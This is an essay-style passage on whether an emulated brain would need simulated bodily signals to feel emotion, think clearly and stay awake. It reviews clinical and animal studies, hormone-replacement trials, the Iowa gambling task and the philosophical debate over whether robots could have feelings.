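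More recent work has found smaller and more specific differences. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and anger-provoking scenes. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues found that 30 patients felt more detached from their bodies than 16 healthy people did. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites evidence that patients tend to work out what others feel by reasoning instead of by sharing the emotion. None of these findings shows an absence of emotion. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, who scanned patients' brains during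 an emotional learning task, call the evidence for an emotional deficit "equivocal".

The spinal studies make it very unlikely that feelings consist only of signals from the body below the neck. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems*, a speculative paper that gives the organs an important role in consciousness, accepts that people with injuries at the top of the neck still think and feel emotion. But Hohmann's patients may have been right that something was missing. Both studies found fewer bodily sensations of fear after higher injuries. They differ on whether this weakens the fear itself, which may partly reflect different views of what counts as the fear.

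### When the body stops responding

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease in which the nerves that control the organs degenerate, usually starting in middle age. Patients can still move and feel their limbs, but when they are frightened, their hearts and blood vessels respond weakly or not at all. Researchers can therefore study these patients to test whether emotions need the automatic responses that James thought were important, without the added effects of paralysis.

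*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (2004) compared patients with pure autonomic failure with healthy people. The patients did as well as the healthy group at recognising emotional expressions and working out what other people were thinking. They also performed normally on a gambling task that people with certain kinds of brain damage do badly on. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on a person's own feelings. The paper describes this result as provisional and suggests that patients who fall ill late in life can rely on established habits and the brain's "as-if" representations of bodily responses.

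The battery mostly tested understanding and choice, though, so a person could score well while feeling very little. Hugo Critchley and colleagues had reported in 2001 that emotional experience seemed subtly blunted in this disease. A small loss like this fits Gelernter's remark that the body is a resonator or amplifier better than it fits his earlier claim that emotion requires a body.

The disease can also affect the brain, as well as the nerves to the organs. Alnasser Alsukhni, Vichayanrat and colleagues, in *Abnormal dopamine transporter imaging in pure autonomic failure*, note that some patients later develop brain disorders. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found problems with speed, attention and planning in some patients, and suspected that low blood pressure was leaving the brain with too little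 blood. Either could blunt emotion for reasons unrelated to feedback from the body.

The body can still respond to emotion in pure autonomic failure. *Stress induced hypotension in pure autonomic failure* (Thijs and van Dijk, 2006) describes a 47-year-old woman with the disease who got dizzy when she was upset. A portable monitor showed that her blood pressure fell to a dangerously low 50/30 during emotional stress. Her brain was therefore receiving strong signals from her body, but not the ones that normally accompany fear.

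People with Parkinson's disease provide a weaker test of the same idea. In *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson’s Disease*, patients sorted emotional pictures normally into pleasant or unpleasant and exciting or calm, but they sweated less than usual in response to the unpleasant and exciting ones. Some earlier studies found that patients' ratings were blunted too. Those blunted ratings don't show that weak bodily responses were to blame, because damage to the brain's dopamine system could also explain them. But normal ratings alongside weak sweating suggest that people can recognise how emotional a picture is without much feedback from their sweat glands.

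### Panic without an amygdala

The few people who have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain, usually to a rare genetic disease, show remarkably little fear of external threats. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013), three of them inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating, and all three panicked.

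According to Riehl's press release for the University of Iowa, the patients took one deep breath, gasped, and tried to tear off their masks as their heart rates shot up. They said afterwards that the sensations were completely new to them. The researchers were surprised because one of them had shown that the mouse amygdala can detect carbon dioxide directly and produce fear, and he had expected the same in people.

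Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked in the same test. If each patient had also had a one in four chance of panicking, the chance of all three panicking would have been 1 in 64. With so few people the true odds are uncertain, but the amygdala may normally restrain this kind of panic as well as help cause other kinds of fear.

Healthy people vary a lot in how they respond to inhaled carbon dioxide. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people four gas mixtures containing 0 to 35% carbon dioxide. Higher doses produced stronger feelings that matched the psychiatric definition of panic, and older people were less sensitive. The review *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* reports that healthy volunteers rarely have a full panic attack in such tests, whereas most people with panic disorder do.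 Blood chemistry is therefore a powerful cause of fear, but how much fear it causes depends on the person's brain.

Researchers later gave a drug that acts on the heart and breathing to two of Feinstein's patients, who were twins. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the twins reacted differently and the researchers could not explain why. The researchers suggested that some fear is a response to a change in the body, such as a sudden loss of oxygen.

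This supports part of James's theory. A change inside the body can produce intense fear without an outside threat, even in people who are otherwise hard to frighten. But these patients had lost part of the brain and still had feedback from their bodies, so the experiment can't show that fear depends on it. Carbon dioxide also enters the brain easily and acts on cells in the brainstem, so some of the panic may start there without any signal from the heart or lungs.

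In an emulation, the carbon dioxide level would be a variable in the simulated blood. If engineers left it out, the emulation might never feel that it was suffocating. If they set it too high, the emulation could panic constantly, and removing its amygdala might not help.

### Pacing a mouse's heart

Researchers have long had trouble testing whether a fast heartbeat causes fear, because drugs that speed up the heart also affect other organs. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) solved this problem with optogenetics. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice, then fitted the mice with vests carrying a light. Each flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. During tests, the flashes drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds.

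The racing heart did not seem to bother the mice in itself. When free to choose, they spent equal time in a chamber with the light on and one with it off. They behaved differently only where there was something to fear. In a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones, the paced mice spent less time in the open arms than mice without the protein. They also avoided the middle of an open arena.

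The clearest result came from a task in which thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. When there was no risk of a shock, the paced mice pressed as often as the unpaced mice. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the eight unpaced mice kept pressing at about the same rate, but the eight paced mice slowed down, and three of them gave up before the end. The unpaced mice became this cautious only when the researchers raised the risk to three presses in ten.

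Hsueh and colleagues then looked for the brain region responsible. Pacing increased activity in the posterior insula, a part of the cortex that processes signals from the organs. When the researchers silenced this region, all six paced mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one in six without silencing. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no such difference.

This is the best evidence that the heart can affect emotion, and it fits Schachter and Singer's theory surprisingly well. A fast heartbeat made no difference in a safe place but increased caution in a risky one, as if the mice needed a reason for their racing hearts. James's theory can explain the result only if a racing heart is too small a part of fear to be unpleasant by itself. The result fits Cannon's view least, because he gave the organs very little influence. If a change in heartbeat alone can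 make a thirsty animal stop drinking, it is too strong to claim that the evidence against the body's role is overwhelming.

The study has some weaknesses. The experimenters knew which mice had the protein, although software tracked the mice in the maze and the arena. Some groups had only five or six animals. The pacing came in short, very fast bursts, unlike the steady rise in heart rate during an ordinary fright. The pacing could also lower blood pressure, though Hsueh and colleagues argue that drugs with that effect tend to calm animals or leave them unchanged. *Cardiac optogenetics*, an independent commentary by Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), calls the result an "anxiety-like state". This wording is sensible because avoiding the open arms of a maze doesn't show that a mouse feels anxious.

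Hsueh and colleagues could speed up the heart but could not slow it below its usual rate, so they could not test whether fear needs a racing heart. That test would require frightening mice while keeping their hearts slow. In a control experiment that comes fairly close, they silenced the posterior insula without pacing the heart, and the mice became no braver in the maze and no more willing to risk a shock. Ordinary caution therefore didn't seem to depend on that region, although feedback from the heart could have reached the brain in other ways.

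The nearest equivalent in people is taking beta-blockers, drugs that stop adrenaline from speeding up the heart. Bermond and colleagues describe research by Peter Tyrer and others in which these drugs reduced fear in people with anxiety disorders but had no effect on most healthy people. Tyrer also gave healthy volunteers drugs with the opposite effect, and only those who said they judged their anxiety by their bodily symptoms were sensitive to the drugs. If people differ in this way, the same simulated heart could matter much more to a copy of one person than to a copy of another.

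The mouse results suggest that even a crude simulated heart, which supplied little more than a heart rate, would be worth including. They also suggest that a bug that made the simulated heart race might not bother a copy sitting at home, but could make the copy reluctant to cross a road.

### What every patient still had

None of these studies removed all feedback from the body. The vagus nerves run outside the spinal cord, so Hohmann's and Bermond's patients still received signals from the heart, lungs and gut, as well as from the face and throat. Their blood still carried hormones to the brain. The patients with autonomic failure could feel their muscles tense and their breathing change. The patients who panicked on carbon dioxide had normal bodily responses. Everyone in these studies had also grown up with a body, and most had felt ordinary emotions for decades.

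The evidence that bodily signals shape emotion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that emotion requires them. If all bodily feedback were essential, the spinal patients should have lost far more emotion than they did. But a brain might need only a little feedback, perhaps no more than the vagus nerves supply, and no patient can show what would happen without even that. A mind that never had a working body is a separate case, because a copy of an adult would start with learned responses and as-if representations, while a simulated brain that developed from infancy without a body might have neither.

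The effect on emotion also depends on what replaces the missing signals. After a high spinal injury, the brain can no longer speed up the heart through the sympathetic nerves, but the vagus nerves still carry signals of a fairly calm heartbeat, which is more like a clamped signal than a missing one. On Seth and Barrett's account, these calm signals could weaken fear more than having no signals would, so Hohmann's patients might have lost more feeling than a copy with no signals, whereas on James's account the copy should lose more.

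A working emulation could settle much of this. Engineers could run the same brain through the same encounter with a simulated lorry three times, once with a responsive body, once with every bodily signal held at its resting level, and once with no bodily signals. They could then compare activity in the amygdala and insula, the release of noradrenaline, and what the copy said about its fear. They would have to repeat the test after some months, because a copy that was still frightened without a responsive body on its first day might be relying on what it had learned from its old body.

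## Would a mind still work without signals from the body?

A copy that lost its fear could still hold a conversation or do its accounts. Losing every signal from the body might do more damage, leaving the copy confused, hallucinating, or unable to wake up.

### Three ways to connect a copied brain

Engineers could give a copied brain no bodily input, clamp each input at a normal value, or connect the brain to a simulated body.

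| | No bodily input | Clamped input | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves from the heart | Silent | A steady 70 beats a minute | Speed up at the lorry's horn |
| Cortisol | Zero | One average level, day and night | Daily rhythm, hourly pulses, surges after a fright |
| Signals from the gut | Silent | Those of someone who ate an hour ago | Change with each meal |
| What engineers must build | Nothing | A list of constants | Models of the organs |

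A simulated brain can lack bodily input in two ways. If the brain model includes cortisol receptors and the program sets cortisol to zero, the copy is like someone whose adrenal glands have failed. Engineers might instead leave out the receptors too and fit the model's neurons to recordings from healthy brain tissue. That tissue contained cortisol, so the neurons would behave as if cortisol were fixed at its level during the recordings. Leaving a hormone and its receptors out of the model could therefore be safer than including the receptors and setting the hormone to zero.

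### Taking signals away one at a time

In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, the science fiction writer Nick Wolven writes that enthusiasts for emulation usually answer worries about the body by saying that bodily signals are only inputs to the brain, so engineers can remove one and see what happens. They argue that plenty of people live without sight or hearing, and that a person with no body might be better off without hunger. If a signal turns out to be essential, they say, engineers can put it back, perhaps as a "hunger app".

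Wolven doubts that putting signals back would be easy. He compares the brain to a thermostat that turns the heating on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and off above 76. Those rules take a minute to program, but the simulated thermostat does nothing until someone supplies temperatures. To supply realistic ones for a house in Fairbanks, Alaska, the programmer would have to know about the weather, the time of year and the house. A brain's inputs would likewise have to change from moment to moment to fit what the person is doing. Wolven doesn't think trial and error would solve this, and compares it to flipping bits in a corrupted file without knowing what the file should contain.

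Wolven's objection to guesswork is fair, but engineers wouldn't have to guess at everything. They could start from existing models of glucose and cortisol. They would also know roughly what result they wanted, a copy that behaves like the original. The objection is stronger for signals that few people have recorded, such as most of those in the vagus nerves.

Removing signals one at a time has another weakness, because the body often sends the same message in several ways. Suppose a brain stays alert as long as it gets either of two signals. Engineers who removed each one separately would conclude that neither was needed, but the copy would no longer stay alert if they removed both. To find such cases, they would have to test signals in combination, and 100 signals form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

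Engineers could work faster by starting with a full simulated body and removing one signal at a time, restoring it only if the copy got worse. That would take 100 steps, although the order of removal would affect which signals seemed essential. Engineers would also have to wait between steps, since some hormones act over weeks. If the copy can suffer, failed tests could also cause it to suffer.

Nobody can run these tests yet, but people have lost various parts of the normal traffic between brain and body, sometimes by choice.

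### Students in a cubicle

The most famous experiment took place in the psychologist Donald Hebb's department at McGill University in Montreal. In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott reported paying male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small, lit cubicle. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. A foam pillow and the hum of machinery masked most sounds. The students could get up only to eat and use the toilet.

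Few students lasted more than two or three days. They had trouble concentrating, and many began to hallucinate, seeing anything from simple patterns to whole scenes. One student saw a procession of squirrels with sacks over their shoulders. An article in The Conversation cites Hebb's experiments to argue that an uploaded brain would go insane unless it had an artificial body to perceive and act with.

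The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The students lost most of what they normally saw, heard and touched, but their hearts, stomachs and glands went on sending signals. If the results are reliable, they are a reason to give a copy something to look at and do, but they don't show that it needs simulated internal organs.

The students' expectations may also have affected the results. In 1964 the psychiatrist Martin Orne and the psychologist Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours, without depriving them of much. Half of them first gave a medical history, signed an alarming release form, and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a "panic button". The researchers told the others that they were a comparison group. The volunteers who had seen the panic button reported more strange experiences and did worse on several tests.

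This doesn't prove that expectation caused the McGill results. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, a paper on a different illusion, cites Orne's own view that studies of expectation can only show whether an experiment's design rules out expectation as an explanation. The McGill design didn't rule it out. Orne and Scheibe's volunteers also spent four hours in the room, compared with three days at McGill.

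Later research hasn't settled how much of the effect is real. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* acknowledges that participants may have responded to what they thought the researchers wanted. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* found that a general tendency to hallucinate best predicted strange experiences, and treats this as early evidence that perception really changes. The two explanations are hard to separate because isolation seems to make people more suggestible, an effect that *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* describes in experiments lasting up to seven days. A student who expected to hallucinate might therefore have become more likely to do so the longer he stayed.

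### People in a tank

The neuroscientist John Lilly visited Hebb's laboratory. *On ‘modified human agents’* reports that he saw classified isolation experiments there and used parts of them in his own research. Lilly later invented the flotation tank, in which people now pay to float in warm, salty water, usually in darkness and silence.

In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (2018), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested floatation-REST on 50 people with anxiety disorders, most of whom were also depressed. The participants floated for an hour, with very little to see, hear, smell or feel, and became less anxious. A later paper, *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, reports that the benefit of single sessions lasts more than 48 hours.

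The 2018 study had no comparison group. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST (restricted environmental stimulation technique)*, randomly assigned 25 anxious people to twelve float sessions and another 25 to a waiting list. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who go to float generally expect to relax. That expectation could have made the tank more pleasant, just as expectation may have made the McGill cubicle more unpleasant.

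So losing most of the external senses can be unpleasant or soothing, depending on how long it lasts and probably on what the person expects. A copy that could end its isolation at any time might enjoy an hour of it, though none of these studies suggests that it would enjoy a year.

Floating also seems to draw attention to the inside of the body, as the title of *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* indicates. A dark, silent tank leaves little to notice except breathing and heartbeat. A copy with a detailed virtual world but no organs would be in roughly the opposite situation, and isolation research provides almost no evidence about that.

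### People who cannot move

Damage to the front of the brainstem, often from a stroke, can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake but unable to move or speak. Most patients can still communicate by moving their eyes.

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, say that patients with the syndrome have a better quality of life than carers and relatives assume. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 patients in which 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58% would not want doctors to restart their hearts, and 7% wanted euthanasia. The results may be missing patients who were too ill or too unhappy to answer.

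The happier answers seem to last. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013, and nearly 75% reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Patients' level of disability in 2007 didn't predict their quality of life six years later.

Patients with locked-in syndrome have mostly lost the signals from the brain to the muscles, but many signals from the body still reach the brain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain. Their hormones also reach the brain as before. These patients are therefore good evidence that a mind can work, and even be content, without controlling a body, but weak evidence about a mind that receives no signals from one.

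These patients do lose feedback from their own movements, including facial expressions. Gizmodo cites a 1988 experiment as evidence that people feel happier when they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016, they didn't find the effect. Most of the patients in the survey were happy even though they couldn't smile normally. Engineers could probably leave a copy's face muscles until last, although it would need them to talk.

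### Cortex that doesn't wake up

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by disconnecting a large part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from everything else. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The rest of the brain keeps working, and the child can go on to live a satisfying life. The disconnected part can no longer receive signals from the body or move anything.

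Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied this tissue in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. They compared electrical recordings from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and 6 to 36 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and the back part of one hemisphere in the other three.

The researchers measured how quickly the power of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. The relationship is roughly:

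*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*^*β*

*P* is the power at frequency *f*, and *β*, the spectral exponent, is negative. If *β* is −2, activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second, and if *β* is −3, it has a thousandth. The exponent gets more negative as people fall into deep sleep or go under anaesthesia, because slow waves then make up more of the total power.

After surgery, the exponent over the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings of 44 healthy children. The values for the disconnected cortex fell between those of the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the values for the opposite side of the brain resembled those seen in wakefulness.

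The rest of the cortex had also lost its connections to the disconnected tissue, but kept those to the thalamus and brainstem. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the slow waves come from losing those deeper inputs. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when neurons in the brainstem release less of the neuromodulators that keep the cortex alert. The disconnected cortex had lost most of its supply of these neuromodulators and its ordinary signals from the thalamus, so the study can't show how much each loss contributed.

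Blood still flowed through the disconnected cortex, so it presumably still received cortisol and the other hormones that enter the brain, but these were not enough to keep it awake. If engineers copied only someone's cortex, on the theory that thinking happens there, the resulting mind might sleep permanently, even if they also simulated the glands perfectly.

The recordings have limits. The diseased side already looked slightly drowsy before surgery. Afterwards, its slow waves were smaller and longer than in real sleep, and the short bursts of faster activity called spindles were missing. Colombo and colleagues think the tissue probably has little or no awareness, but they warn against relying on slow waves alone, since people with one rare genetic condition have them while conscious. Researchers have also interpreted brain scans differently. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020),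 in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, inferred reduced consciousness, while a later team suggested that the tissue might be an "island of awareness" that could have something like dreams.

### Awake without a body

A copy of the whole brain would include the brainstem, so it would make its own arousal chemicals. Experiments on cats suggest that the brainstem doesn't need signals from the body to keep making them.

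In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the nervous systems of cats at two heights. When he cut between the spinal cord and the brain, the brain still alternated between sleeping and waking. When he cut higher, through the midbrain, it showed only sleep. Bremer thought the higher cut put the brain to sleep by depriving it of sensation. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found a better explanation when they showed that stimulating the core of the brainstem produces waking activity. Later experimenters cut the main sensory pathways but spared that core, and their cats could still wake up.

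In 1959 Moruzzi's group in Pisa cut through the middle of cats' brainstems, between the levels of Bremer's two cuts. This blocked signals from the spinal cord, the vagus nerves and the face, leaving the brain with little except sight and smell. The cats' brains looked awake for most of the day, longer than normal cats' brains do, and their eyes followed moving objects. No patient has lost so many bodily signals, so this is the closest anyone has come to keeping a brain working without any nerve signals from the body. It suggests that a simulated copy of a brain would at least be awake without them. But the cats' brains still received hormones through the blood, and the cats could not report whether they were confused.

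### Brains that run on a pump

Researchers have also used machines to keep whole brains supplied with blood or a blood substitute. These experiments could in principle show whether a brain works without the body's hormones, but most of the brains were inactive for other reasons.

In the best-known case, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, connected pigs' brains to a system called BrainEx four hours after death. According to *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*, the system pumped an artificial fluid through the brains and restored some functions of their cells for up to six hours. The brains showed no organised electrical activity, but the fluid contained a drug that dampens the firing of neurons. Medical Xpress' *Scientists restore some functions in a pig's brain hours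 after death* (2019) quotes a statement that everyone had agreed not to go ahead with experiments that revived activity across the brain without clear ethical standards and oversight. The lack of organised activity in these brains is therefore not evidence that a brain needs a body.

The same goes for work on guinea pigs. *Seizure-Induced Acute Glial Activation in the in vitro Isolated Guinea Pig Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the whole brain and kept it at 32°C, several degrees below normal, to maintain a kind of anaesthesia.

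In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (2023), Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues tried to preserve brain activity in two anaesthetised pigs. They separated the head's blood supply from the rest of the body for up to five hours, using a pump in place of the heart and keeping the blood's oxygen, salts and temperature close to normal. The electrical activity of both brains hardly changed. Isolated brains had shown only weak activity in earlier experiments on monkeys and dogs, and Shariff and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the blood was pumped in a steady stream rather than in pulses.

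Their pump imitated the pulse by replaying one recorded heartbeat on a loop. For the second pig, they used the first pig's heartbeat, scaled up. This is close to the clamped design, and the brains apparently tolerated it. But there were only two pigs, both under anaesthesia, and their nerves were still in place. Some of the blood came from donor pigs, so it would have contained some hormones even though the brain no longer received fresh ones from the adrenal glands. The experiment suggests that a brain can keep up its normal rhythms for several hours on an unchanging heartbeat, but it can't show whether the pig would have had the same mind on waking.

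Organs also support the brain in ways that a simulation can skip. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, researchers kept isolated pigs' brains on a circuit of blood, in some cases with a liver attached. The liver helped preserve the neurons and the brain's electrical activity. A living brain needs something to process waste and keep the blood healthy, but simulated neurons don't die from unhealthy blood unless someone programs them to. A copy would therefore avoid some of the harm that a real brain suffers when it is separated from its body.

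### Living on replacement hormones

For decades, doctors have kept one hormone at a nearly constant level in some patients. The thyroid gland makes this hormone, which affects how cells use energy and which genes they switch on. People who have had the gland removed usually take the hormone as one tablet a day. Half of it is still in the blood after about a week, so its level hardly changes between tablets. Most of these people think and feel normally, although some say they never feel quite as well as before.

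Without the tablets, they would gradually become slow, forgetful, sleepy and low in mood. In 1949 the British doctor Richard Asher described 14 patients whose severe lack of thyroid hormone had caused psychosis. Many recovered with treatment. Babies born without the hormone can develop lasting intellectual disability unless treatment starts early, so a simulated brain that developed from infancy would need the hormone even more than a copied adult brain would.

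Holding a signal at a normal value can be much better than setting it to zero, as thyroid hormone shows. Thyroid hormone is an unusually easy case because the body doesn't use it to react to sudden events. Cortisol is a harder case. Two small trials have tested what happens when it arrives in an unnatural pattern.

In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (2021), Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues used a drug to stop 15 healthy men making their own cortisol, then replaced it in three ways. Each man spent five days on a pump that delivered cortisol in pulses every three hours, five on a pump that delivered it smoothly, and five on tablets. The total dose was the same. Both pumps gave more in the early morning and less at night, so the smooth version removed the pulses but kept the daily rhythm.

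Without the pulses, the men had more energy and concentrated better in the morning, but their mood declined as the day went on. With pulses, they were more tired in the morning, and their mood was best in the evening. The review *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* reports that cortisol without pulses also made volunteers interpret ambiguous emotional cues more negatively.

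*Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* (Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues, 2023) compared hydrocortisone pumped in pulses with ordinary hydrocortisone tablets in 21 people whose adrenal glands had failed. Each treatment lasted six weeks, and neither the patients nor the staff knew which one was active. The treatments did not differ on the main test, recognising facial expressions, or on a test of working memory. Patients felt less tired and were in a better mood on the pulses. But in the three patients whose blood the researchers sampled for a full day, the pump produced 17 to 54% more total exposure to cortisol than the tablets did, so the timing may not explain all of the improvement.

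Going by these trials, a copy with smooth cortisol could think much as the original did but might be cheerful at different times of day. Nobody in either trial had constant cortisol, however. Night-shift work partly flattens the daily rhythm, and *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency* links disrupted rhythms to problems with thinking, though shift workers also sleep badly. Neither trial tested how people with smooth cortisol would cope with a fright or an argument, which is when a constant level would differ most from a normal one.

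### Can people think without emotion?

If human thought needs emotion, as Gelernter claims, a copy that was awake and clear-headed might still not think like a person. Researchers have tested a similar idea on people whose brain damage blunted their emotions.

Damasio's best-known patient is a man he calls Elliot. Surgeons removed a tumour from behind Elliot's forehead, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible ways to handle a social problem and predict their results, but he couldn't choose between them. At work he would spend hours deciding how to sort papers. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and described all this calmly, as if it had happened to someone else. He told Damasio that things that had once moved him no longer did.

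Damasio concluded that people need emotion to make decisions. In his view, a bad option normally triggers a faint bodily reaction, or the brain's imitation of one, which steers a person away from it before they know why. He calls these reactions somatic markers. Elliot could reason about his options, but none of them felt better or worse to him.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others introduced a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to test this. Players pick 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss.

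| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players started by sampling all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept going back to A and B. In 1997 Bechara's team reported that healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, even before they could say which decks were bad. This looked like good evidence that the body warns people of danger before they consciously recognise it.

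Critics have found other explanations for most of this. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who played well usually already knew which decks were better, so they didn't need a bodily hunch. Another team rearranged the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing those decks. The sweating may therefore reflect how much money is at stake.

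The patients' difficulty may not be emotional either. Decks A and B look best until their large losses appear, so players have to learn a preference and then reverse it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with this kind of frontal damage played as well as healthy people. Patients with pure autonomic failure also play normally. Damasio's as-if loop could explain this, but it makes his theory harder to test.

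Elliot's case is still a problem for anyone who thinks a purely logical copy would function well. It also counts against the strongest version of Gelernter's claim, since Elliot could think. He is closer to the good analyst that Gelernter says a machine without emotion might become. The gambling task doesn't test Gelernter's more specific claim that people need emotion to find analogies and create things.

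Elliot had a normal body throughout but was missing brain tissue, so even a perfect simulated body wouldn't have helped him. For a copy's judgement, simulating the frontal lobes accurately may matter more than simulating the heart.

### Choosing to feel less

If a mind can work without some of its bodily signals, someone will have to decide which ones to keep, and pain is an obvious candidate for removal. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg suggests that engineers could block the output of a simulated brain's pain systems to create "perfect painkillers" without the side effects of drugs. He warns that this depends on knowing which systems produce suffering. If some remained undiscovered, a copy could be in distress while its readings looked fine.

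The economist Robin Hanson expects much of this to happen for practical reasons. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines a society of emulated workers who live mostly in virtual reality. They never need to be very hungry, cold, ill or in pain, and they eat only if they want to. Hanson also expects competition between copies to push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. An employer might then remove hunger because lunch breaks cost money, or keep a drive that made the worker unhappy but productive. Unlike Sandberg's painkillers, changes made for someone else's profit may not benefit the copy.

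People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they may not notice, for example, that a stove is burning their hand. Pain is therefore worth keeping in a body that can get hurt. A simulated body doesn't have to burn or break, so a simulated mind could do without pain. It might need to relearn to protect its body if it ever controlled a robot.

Hunger would be harder to remove without changing the person. Wolven points out that people feel it as tiredness, irritation, anticipation and cravings, and that it affects how they organise their days and social lives. Hunger is also part of what makes food enjoyable. In the version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory where drive is the square of the distance from the set point, someone 20 units short of energy gets a reward of 400 from a meal that restores them completely. If engineers never let the shortfall go above 10, the largest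 possible reward from a meal is 100, so halving the shortfall removes three-quarters of the reward.

Sandberg thinks smaller adjustments could also change experience. He told Gizmodo that life might feel different with permanently ideal levels of glucose and oxygen, or without the adenosine that makes people tired, and that being scared would feel different without the flutter in the stomach. He thinks that could sometimes be an improvement.

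A copy could change this choice repeatedly if whoever ran the program let it. For example, it could switch hunger on an hour before dinner with friends and off again at bedtime.

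## Would simulated emotions be felt?

Switching hunger on before dinner would be pointless if the copy felt nothing. Suppose the program reproduces all the signals that matter, from the synapses to the adrenal glands. When a simulated lorry sounds its horn, the copy jumps, its amygdala and locus coeruleus respond as the original person's would have, and it says afterwards that it was terrified. Philosophers have argued about machines like this for more than sixty years and still disagree about whether they would feel any fear.

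### Robots that can break but not die

In a 1959 paper, the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots could not have feelings. He wrote that robots are "mechanisms, not organisms, not living creatures" (quoted in Long 1994, *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*), so a robot could break down but could never be dead. He concluded that robots have no feelings because only living creatures can literally have them.

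Ziff rested much of this on how people use words. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports a version that Ziff gave in conversation. If something in a garden looked and grew like a flower but had gears and miniature furnaces inside, people would call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant, so they must judge whether a thing is alive by its structure, not its behaviour. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that the argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. A better robot would still be a mechanism, and so would a simulated brain.

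J.J.C. Smart, another philosopher, replied three months later in *Professor Ziff on robots*. He argued that being an artefact doesn't rule out being alive. If Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, but nobody would conclude that they felt nothing.

Putnam replied that people judge plants by their structure because plants don't do much, but that the organisation of behaviour counts for more with animals, and especially with people. He added that a robot in love is imaginable, unlike a married bachelor. The claim that a robot has feelings may be false, but it doesn't contradict itself, so we can't settle whether it's true from the meanings of words.

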